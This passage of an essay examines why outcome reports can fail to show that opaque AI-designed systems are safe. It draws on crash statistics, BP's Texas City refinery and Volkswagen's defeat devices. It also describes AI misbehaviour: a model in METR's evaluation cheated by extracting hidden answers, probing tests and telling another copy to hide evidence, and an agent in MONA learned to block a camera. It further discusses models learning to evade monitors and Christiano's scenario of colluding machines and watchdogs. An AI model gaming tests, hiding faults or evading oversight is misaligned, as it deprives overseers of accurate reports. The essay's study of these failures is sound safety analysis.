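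Systems that make decisions infrequently are an exception. If a program makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, even the stricter standard would take only about 1.3 years of testing. At the same testing speed, a network that adjusts a reactor ten times a second would take as long to test as to run.

Two specialists in software reliability, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking how much a clean record should change an observer's mind. Suppose that the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

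t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. Anyone much more confident than this must have other reasons, such as knowing how people built the system.

Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. This is partly why aviation regulators also look at how developers wrote the software.

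These results apply to human-written software as much as to trained networks. Engineers can sometimes supplement tests of human-written software with a proof or a review of the design. If nobody understands how a network works internally, its operator has less evidence to add to the tests.

### Driverless cars

Cars are a more hopeful case, because people are used to a much higher rate of failure. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

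Showing that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If they caused 20 percent fewer deaths, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. Human driving might also change in the meantime, since the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles as recently as 1994.

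Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car was no worse. Even so, Kalra and Paddock found that showing a 20 percent improvement would take 161 million miles.

Outcome reports have become more important because of how companies build self-driving cars. Traditionally, one part of the software identified nearby objects, another predicted their movements and a third planned a path. These parts worked as layers, so after a crash an engineer could check whether the system had failed to detect a pedestrian or had detected her and planned a bad path. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, and developers train it as a whole. This avoids losing information between separate parts, but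 the network may contain nothing that an engineer can read as a list of pedestrians.

In 2016 Nvidia demonstrated a simple end-to-end system, a network that learned to steer from camera images. In 2024 Tesla announced that an end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code in its system for driving on city streets. A human driver still had to supervise, so the crash record measured the person and the network together. Many designs fall between end-to-end networks and layered engineering. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says it trains its networks together but keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers can check.

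The best evidence so far comes from Waymo's cars. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared the cars' crash rates over 7.1 million driverless miles with human crash rates, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. They found that the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent lower than the human rate, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent lower, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

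In 2025 the same group published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark covered similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). The researchers found no type of crash that was significantly more common.

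Waymo employees wrote these papers, and the company supplied the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check because it compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers, which is consistent with the mileage-based results. But the mix can't show how often either kind of driver crashes.

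Insurance claims are another check, since the other people in a crash have their own reasons to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

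The injury figure rests on two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. If 26 is exactly right, two claims are compatible with a true reduction of about 72 to 99 percent. That range is wide, but even a 72 percent reduction would be a big improvement.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required even with no deaths. People had also died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause that death, but the death counts in the comparison because human drivers' totals also include deaths they did not cause.

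Waymo also changed its software while its cars drove these miles. A regulator can learn from the 56.7 million miles how the cars performed over that period, but not exactly how safe today's version is. If an update made the cars worse in a rare situation, the change would be hidden among results from years of earlier driving. These results also cannot show that a network without readable parts would be equally safe, because Waymo's design keeps some readable parts.

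### When outcome reports are enough

Outcome reports work best when failures are frequent enough to count and no single failure can do unlimited harm. Suppose a payment system has handled a million transactions without an error. Its error rate could still be 3 in a million. At that rate, if the worst possible error costs $1,000, the expected loss is at most $0.003 per transaction, and the bank can probably accept the risk. If one error could cost $10 billion, the expected loss could be as high as $30,000 per transaction.

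Conditions, including the system, its users and the decisions they make with it, also have to stay much as they were when people collected the results. Decisions were the problem with the asthma model, because a hospital that acted on its prediction would have changed the care that the prediction depended on. An operator can handle gradual change by continuing to measure, provided that new failures appear while they still do little harm.

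Failures must be reasonably independent too, or the operator has fewer trials than it seems. Suppose that 1,000 cars run the same software for a year, giving 365,000 days of driving. If the results of cars on the same day have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because of shared weather and updates, a standard adjustment divides the sample by

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 11.

The cars then provide about as much evidence as 33,000 independent days. Independence also affects the harm, because a city can deal with 1,000 breakdowns spread over a year more easily than 1,000 on the same morning.

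Finally, the system must not be able to influence the measurement except by doing its job. A driverless car can't easily persuade an injured stranger not to file a claim. But the factory in Christiano's story could collude with the auditors who valued its output, so their good reports were weak evidence that it was doing its job.

The anonymous reader's mining robot could meet all these conditions for ordinary performance. The owners could weigh the ore themselves every day, and a bad day would cost them little. But the robot would not meet them all for a tunnel collapse that killed everyone underground. Even after 1,000 days without a collapse, the true rate could still be one every 333 days, so before sending anyone down, the owners would need an engineer who understood what was holding up the roof.

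## What outcome reports miss

The owners of the mining robot could not tell from a good daily tonnage whether the tunnel roof would hold. The gap is easy to see when the report is about ore and the danger comes from rock, but people are more likely to miss it when they believe their figures already measure safety.

### A refinery with a good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured another 180. Workers were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The indicator showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a backup alarm failed too. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

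The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) partly blames how BP measured safety. Managers focused mainly on the personal injury rate, and in July 2004 they told a visiting executive that it was the "best ever". But the number of incidents in which hazardous material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A burst pipe caused a $30 million fire in March 2004, and three workers died in accidents that year. Senior executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

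Injuries and explosions have largely different causes. A harness may save a worker from a fall, but it won't stop a corroded pipe from failing. Injuries are also frequent enough to count, but major accidents are rare, and the refinery's process safety manager warned in 2004 that this made them easy to ignore. Government inspectors also tended to miss the risk of major accidents because they concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates.

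BP could have got a useful warning from another outcome, the number of leaks, which it recorded but didn't use to manage the site. Some people at the refinery also knew how bad things were. The refinery's 2005 business plan included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But a person has to know something about how refineries explode to see that leaks matter more than falls. If machine learning had designed the refinery and nobody understood it, its managers might not have known what to count.

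People also neglect work that no longer counts towards their score. The refinery completed 95 percent of its process safety tasks on time in 2002, but only 79 percent in 2004. The process safety manager noted that the rate had fallen since 2003, when this measure stopped counting towards bonuses.

### A car without a beam

In the discussion of Christiano's story, one reader doubted that a design system judged by results could do much harm by accident. He wrote that a car is just a box with wheels and an engine, and that a system could hardly hide a machine gun in the steering wheel unintentionally. The anonymous reader agreed, since a gun would add weight and cost with no benefit, but he thought the system was far more likely to take something out. If no crash test depends on a piece of structure, removing it makes the car lighter and cheaper. The car still passes every test, but people die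 in a crash they would have survived in a more conservative design. The car might also wear out too soon.

Every figure in the system's report in this example is true, but the report doesn't show that a beam is missing, because no test depends on the beam.

The reader added that human designers do the same thing, and there is good evidence for this. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, began a crash test in which a barrier hits only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. Manufacturers improved their cars. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger side too. Some models visibly had extra structure on only one side, but others looked symmetrical and still performed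 differently on the two sides, so inspection wouldn't have found every problem.

A search algorithm could be more likely than a team of engineers to find a car design that passes the crash tests but protects people poorly in other crashes, because it tries far more designs. Engineers keep some material out of habit or caution, even when nobody can name the test that requires it, while an algorithm keeps material only if it improves the score. For the algorithm to protect people in an untested kind of crash, someone has to think of that crash and add it to the tests.

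### Cars that detected the test

The fault with Volkswagen's diesel cars was different. The test measured the right thing, but the cars changed their behaviour while it was running. Regulators test emissions by running a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, which they publish so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) explains that publishing the pattern also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise it.

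Volkswagen's engine software used signals such as time and distance travelled to detect emissions tests. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the software turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of them in the United States.

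The controls had drawbacks that gave the company a motive. One device stores nitrogen oxides and has to be cleared at least every few minutes, which uses extra fuel. A soot filter might have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but American rules required 120,000.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars passed on laboratory rollers but exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, one emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car stayed within the limit except on a hilly route, so a diesel car could meet the limit on the other roads the researchers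 chose.

A difference between road and laboratory emissions doesn't prove cheating. In an account from West Virginia University (2017), Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said a gap of three or four times over a whole trip would not have surprised him, but 15 to 35 times was much harder to explain. Regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

Contag and colleagues then examined the mechanism by analysing 926 versions of the software for a widely used engine computer. In 406 of them, they found a possible defeat device, the regulators' term for such code. They could do this because people had written the code, and technical documents explaining it were circulating among car enthusiasts. The road tests had shown that something was wrong with two cars. By reading the software, the researchers could work out exactly what conditions triggered the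 change and look for the same kind of code elsewhere.

Someone designed this behaviour, but a trained engine controller could acquire it without anyone intending it. This could happen if training rewarded low emissions in the laboratory and good fuel economy on the road, and the controller's inputs differed between the two. A road test would expose that controller just as well, but investigators would have no written rule to find and might struggle to show what other conditions made it switch.

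### A measurement that depends on the scorer

Researchers who test AI models now have to deal with models that exploit the test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, encountered this in June when assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

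The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
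|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. None is obviously right. The 11.3-hour figure is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, but too low if the model would have solved some of those tasks honestly had cheating been impossible. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that figure's interval is so wide.

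An outcome report isn't enough to choose between the figures, because that requires looking at how the model got its results. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it, and argued that more worrying tendencies would probably also have come to light. By the same reasoning, METR said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more alarming, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide whatever the monitor looks for. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

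A report of no misbehaviour is hard to interpret. If measured misbehaviour falls to zero after a round of training, a developer can't tell from that number whether the model has improved or the monitor is missing more of its misbehaviour.

### Good reports from parts that fail together

Even if every unit reports honestly on the right thing, the reports may not show how likely the units are to fail together. Suppose 100 towns use trained controllers for their water pumps, and each controller fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more towns lose water on the same day is about one in 60 million billion. But if all the controllers fail under the same rare condition, such as an unusual drought, the whole region loses water about once every 1,000 days.

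No town can tell from its own report which case it is in. Either way, it has about one failure in 1,000 days and may reasonably be satisfied with that. A regulator with all 100 reports couldn't tell from the average failure rate, which is the same in both cases. She would have to check whether the towns failed at the same time. That would reveal the pattern, but possibly only after the first regional failure, the event she wanted to prevent.

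Another reader thought Christiano's story resembled the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks had pooled thousands of American mortgages into securities, many of which had the highest credit rating. The ratings depended on the assumption that borrowers in different places would mostly get into trouble at different times. House prices then fell across the country, and many borrowers defaulted together. Banks that needed cash tried to sell similar assets at once, which pushed prices down for all of them. A bank could have passed a check of its own accounts while relying on sales that were possible only if other banks weren't selling too.

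People understood mortgages far better than anyone understands a large neural network, but understanding each part did not protect them. Those who suspected a problem could at least reason about what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. To ask the equivalent question about 100 trained controllers, an engineer has to guess which condition they might all handle badly. A shared weakness would be less likely if the towns bought different controllers, although controllers trained on similar data might still have one.

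### Whether fewer near misses can mean more catastrophes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Christiano worried that trying to reduce near misses might just turn them into "full-blown catastrophes". This sounds paradoxical, since people normally want fewer near misses, and he gave no argument for it in his short reply.

A small calculation shows what he may have had in mind. A company has 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 cause harm. Ninety of the harmful ones leave a report of some kind, and ten leave none. The company rejects every system with a report against it. It keeps 910 systems, ten of them harmful:

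10 / 910 ≈ 1.1 percent.

The share of harmful systems has fallen from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, so the company was right to reject the systems it did. But it can't lower the share again in the same way, because none of the remaining harm is visible. Its records now show no problems, and a manager who trusted those records might give the remaining systems more important work.

The calculation assumes that reports are always correct, that a harmful system missed at first will never be reported, and that systems don't change when the company acts on the reports. The second assumption matters a lot. If each harmful system instead had a 90 percent chance of being reported each year, nine of the remaining ten would probably be reported in the second year. The company would run out of reports while harmful systems remained only if its measurements consistently missed certain kinds of harm.

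Under these assumptions, Christiano's claim is too strong. The ten hidden systems were there from the start, and rejecting the others made none of them worse. His claim needs the third assumption to fail. Say that the company retrains the 90 reported systems until the reports stop, instead of rejecting them. A share h of these systems go on causing harm but no longer leave a report, and the rest become harmless. If a visible fault costs 1 unit and a hidden fault costs k units, the total cost is

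90 + 10k before retraining, and 90hk + 10k after it.

Retraining therefore does more harm than good when

k > 1/h.

If a fifth of the retrained systems only learned to hide their faults, 28 harmful systems would remain instead of 100. The company would be worse off than before if a hidden fault did more than five times as much harm as a visible one. That could easily be true of a refinery, where workers can repair a leak they know about but an unnoticed one may lead to an explosion. It is less likely to be true of a payroll program. So pressure to reduce near misses can cause catastrophes, but only where it does more to hide problems than to prevent them.

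At BP's Texas City refinery, pressure on people kept incidents out of reports. In the five years before the explosion, liquid rose above the range of the level indicator in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, but operators did not report this. The same vent system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. The refinery's business plan stated that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

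Aviation has a better way of using near misses. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but at the time there was no system for warning other airlines.

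In 1976 the American aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them within ten days. Analysts look for causes in the accounts, such as a confusing chart or an ambiguous phrase, and send out warnings. Nobody earns a bonus for receiving fewer reports. NASA cautions that the number of reports does not measure how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

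If a company's engineers found that most of its 90 reported systems had the same flaw, they could look for that flaw in the other 910 and perhaps discover some of the ten whose harm went unreported. But they would have to be able to identify the flaw, and this is where a trained network differs most from an ambiguous phrase.

### Auditors, sensors and quick fixes

The anonymous reader counted on auditors to catch deception, and the Volkswagen case shows that an outside check can be both very effective and remarkably cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the road study at about $69,387, or around 14 cents for each car involved in the case. This leaves out some costs, since a state laboratory did the tests on rollers.

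The researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can drive a car that is on sale. AI companies control access to their most advanced models. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had a legal right to block any that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight. It also says that an evaluation before release can't show whether models are just getting better at evading a company's monitoring. To find that out, an auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

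Auditors also need somebody to act on what they find. BP's internal auditors reported in 2004 that parts of the company did not understand or address their major hazards, but the response at Texas City concentrated on making workers follow rules.

More sensors would have helped at Texas City, where the tower had only one working-level indicator, one backup alarm and a gauge glass that staff had already reported as faulty. But the operators might not have needed a new sensor if their display had compared the flow into the tower with the flow out. Comparing the water flowing in and out would also have revealed the leak at Three Mile Island. This kind of check only works if someone knows which readings should agree.

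Tests that are hard to predict also make cheating harder. European regulators have required road tests for new car models since 2017. *VW defeat devices*, from the International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the original road study, describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions by testing vehicles, without reading their code. Such methods work well when people already know what to measure. The machines in Christiano's story can improve any measurement that people already have, but new measurements require somebody to recognise a danger that nobody is measuring yet. Catching Volkswagen, for example, required the idea of testing its cars on the road.

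The anonymous reader also put a lot of faith in quick correction. If a missing beam killed people, he wrote, a company could add a new term to the score and have another design in prototype that same week, far faster than human organisations manage. That speed would help protect people who bought the next car, but it wouldn't fix the cars already on the road. If a company sells 500,000 cars a year and a weakness takes eight years to appear, it will have sold 4 million before anyone knows about it. Volkswagen's affected cars covered seven model years. Quick correction works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but not for fatal or hidden ones.

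### Judging the process

If results can mislead, people could supervise how a system reaches them. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for this in 2022. They distinguished outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole by judging the final results, from process-based systems, which divide a task into steps that people can understand and judge directly. They preferred process-based systems partly because nobody can wait for the outcome of a 30-year forecast or a major policy before training the system that advises on it. They also thought process-based systems would be safer, because a system trained only on results may learn to game the measurements.

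Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches the same year on arithmetic word problems. Judging only final answers produced about as many correct answers as judging each step, and took less human effort. But among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a mistake in the reasoning fell from 14 percent with the best earlier method to 3.4 percent with the researchers' best method. Someone who counted only correct answers would have missed most of this improvement. To achieve it, the researchers had to use human judgments of the steps, or a model that had learned to imitate such judgments.

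On harder problems, supervising steps also improved the answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had one model write many solutions to each competition problem and another choose the best. The second model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems when trained on people's judgments of each step, and for 72.4 percent when trained on final answers. The two training sets differed, but supervising steps also did better in smaller experiments that compared the methods more fairly.

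This required about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, whereas a computer can check a final answer with almost no human work. Other researchers have tried to avoid the human labeling by having a model continue from each step many times and scoring the step by how often the final answer is right. That takes much less work, but it again scores the process by its results, so a bad step that happens to lead to correct answers gets a good score.

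In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried step-by-step scoring for its R1 model and abandoned it. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether a given step was right, and the model being trained could game the scoring model. They got strong results in mathematics and programming by rewarding correct final answers. One objection to Ought's approach is that human supervision is scarce, and people might do more good by using it to specify the desired outcome better. DeepSeek's experience supports this objection for tasks with answers that a computer can check, but it provides little evidence about long-range forecasts, because nobody has those answers yet.

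Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the safety argument more directly in *MONA*. They trained an agent in a simple simulated room to push a single box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training on results, the agent learned to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push in more boxes and collect extra reward. When the researchers instead rewarded each action only for how good it looked to an overseer at the time, the agent no longer learned to block the camera, because later rewards no longer reinforced that action.

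An agent trained with this method won't discover a brilliant plan whose steps look pointless to the overseer, and it will take a harmful step if the overseer mistakenly approves of it. A factory owner could use the method to prevent machines from corrupting their sensors, but only while someone, or some system she had reason to trust, could still tell which steps made sense. In Christiano's story, people began judging by results because they had lost that ability.

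## Explanations supplied by AI systems

Christiano expected AI systems to understand the machines that people no longer could. If he is right, a factory owner who can't tell why a robot has a certain shape could question an AI system until the answer made sense to her. Premise 1 would then survive in a changed form, because an AI system would still understand each layer and operators could consult it as they now consult specialists. But people would need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, which is hard when they don't understand the subject.

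### Faithful, persuasive and checkable

Suppose the trained pump controller slows the pump, and an AI assistant tells the operator that it did so because demand for water had fallen. The explanation is faithful if a fall in demand did cause the controller to lower the speed. It is persuasive if the operator believes it. It is checkable if she can test it without relying on the assistant. In this case she can give the controller the same readings with a higher figure for demand, and if the speed stays the same, the explanation is wrong.

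An AI system's explanation can be easy to check without accurately describing how the system reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. Anyone can check that this method gives 95, but it was not the one the network had used.

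Someone who only wants a correct sum has no reason to mind if a model's explanation differs from how it computed the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) uses "legibility" for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and compares it to the written opinions people expect from courts. A legible solution, of which a formal proof is the extreme case, lets a reader verify the answer whatever the model's actual reasoning was. An operator who wants to know what a system will do next week needs an explanation that is faithful to its real mechanism, because the system will go on using that mechanism.

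### The watchdog problem

People in Christiano's story ask AI systems for explanations. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some development is part of a growing danger, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones. When people investigate a suspected problem with ordinary AI auditors, the auditors report that nothing is wrong. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem, but cannot demonstrate it in a way that people would understand.

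A report is uninformative if it would have been the same whatever the truth was. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after a warning are

odds before the warning × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none).

A watchdog that always warns is certain to warn whether or not there is danger, so its warning doesn't change the odds of danger. The same is true of the reassurance from a watchdog that always reassures. Consulting both doesn't help, because people already know that the two watchdogs will disagree.

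Now suppose the watchdog has to support its warning with a demonstration that an engineer can follow. It can do this in half the cases where the danger is real, and it fools the engineer in 1 percent of the cases where there is no danger. If she first put the chance of danger at 1 percent, a successful demonstration should raise it to about 34 percent, which is easily enough reason to stop the factory and look.

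One reader asked Christiano why a watchdog could not earn its reward by exposing the machines' plan to seize the cameras. He agreed that demonstrations people could understand would remove much of the problem, since people would train some systems to explain risks to them. His ending therefore requires plans that do not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He suggested, as examples, tiny machines with complicated behaviour and new AI systems designed by other AI systems. Discovering the danger might require experiments too expensive to run, or leaps of intuition that only machines can make. In the engineer's case, the chance of a convincing demonstration when the danger is real would then fall from 50 percent towards the 1 percent for false alarms, and she would learn almost nothing from demonstrations.

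Christiano counted the watchdogs as misaligned because they scared or comforted people according to what people had asked for. Aligned watchdogs would have explained the risks as well as they could and suggested policies to avoid them. A patient can benefit from an honest doctor without being able to check the diagnosis, but in the story nobody knows how to build an AI system that is honest in this way.

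People may also accept a wrong answer because it comes with an explanation. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people use an AI system's advice to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

In the discussion of his story, Christiano suggested that people's own AI assistants could protect them from manipulation. If one system can work out that a message will mislead someone, an equally capable assistant should be able to work that out too, and could filter the message or add a caveat. Another commenter asked how the assistant would distinguish manipulation from an ordinary conversation about ethics, where nobody knows which kinds of argument reliably lead to the truth. This is less of a problem for claims about machinery, because experiments can settle many of them. The larger problem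 is that the assistant must be as capable as the persuader and honest with its user.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Chess provides some of the best evidence that people can learn from a system far better than they are. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

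When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, it has also considered lines that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separates the two, so that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity for a position in the chosen line and z⁻ is the activity for a position in a rejected one. They preferred directions that involved few neurons. They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it, and this stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1 percent of the rest, because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts consistently better than human games did.

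The grandmasters were among the top 0.004 percent of ranked players. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
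| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25 percent) | 24 of 51 (47 percent) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study was small and had no comparison group of similar players who practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, but think that players this strong already do.

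In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop naturally to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This apparently wasted move helps White because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. A strong player can check this explanation by analysing the position with and without the pawn move.

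AlphaZero did not put its concepts into words. The researchers taught them with worked examples, partly to avoid errors that a written explanation might introduce, and warned that their own descriptions of the concepts might be incomplete. They also said it might not be clear what the puzzles for one concept had in common for AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices without learning how its network makes them, so they gained functional knowledge rather than mechanism knowledge.

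An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the mechanism for concepts that people already had. When the researchers shifted the network's activity in the direction of a known concept, AlphaZero became better at puzzles that required that concept. The network was therefore using these directions, at least to some extent, when it chose its moves.

### Explaining gravitational-wave detectors

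In physics, people have had some success working out the explanation themselves. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, or ripples in space-time, by comparing laser light from two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a search program called Urania to look for better designs. It began with a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers that could imitate many detectors, and even the smallest version had up to 187 adjustable numbers. Urania tuned thousands of starting designs and removed parts that had no effect on sensitivity.

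In about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search produced 50 designs that did better in simulation than LIGO Voyager, a planned detector, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for each purpose. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager.

The physicists then examined several of the best designs. Most shared an unusual arrangement in which each arm has its own laser, whereas LIGO splits the light of one laser between its two arms. One design uses two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Light leaves the corner where the arms meet through two outputs. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the two outputs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror across one output then cancels the laser light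 at the other and reinforces the signal.

Other physicists can check this explanation with ordinary optics and use the trick in their own designs. Thompson and Layzell never explained their evolved 32-cell circuit this fully. The detector search could use only standard optical parts in a simulator built on known physics, so it could not exploit effects the simulator left out. It also simplified the designs before anyone tried to understand them.

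The explanations still require a lot of expert work, and the physicists gave them for only some of the 50 designs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, people in this field are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". In *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Krenn told the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light that machines can now find superhuman solutions and that the human task is to understand what they have done. Krenn and Champion (2026) encourage research into how autonomous science might affect scientific understanding. A few physicists can study a few designs a year, but they would fall behind if machines produced new ones every day.

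### Explanations through conversation

AI systems could do more of the explaining by adapting to the listener. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should work out what a person understands through conversation, and use this to help the person understand the model better. They call this "agentic interpretability", and hope that people could use it to learn superhuman concepts instead of falling further behind AI systems.

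A tutor who notices what a pupil has misunderstood can explain better than a textbook can. But the information a model uses to help a person understand can also help it persuade them. Kim and colleagues say that their approach may give up completeness for interactivity, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. It is also difficult to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method. They propose a way to learn from a cooperative model, so people would have to establish by other means that the model is cooperative.

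### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also reward models for solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model on school arithmetic problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

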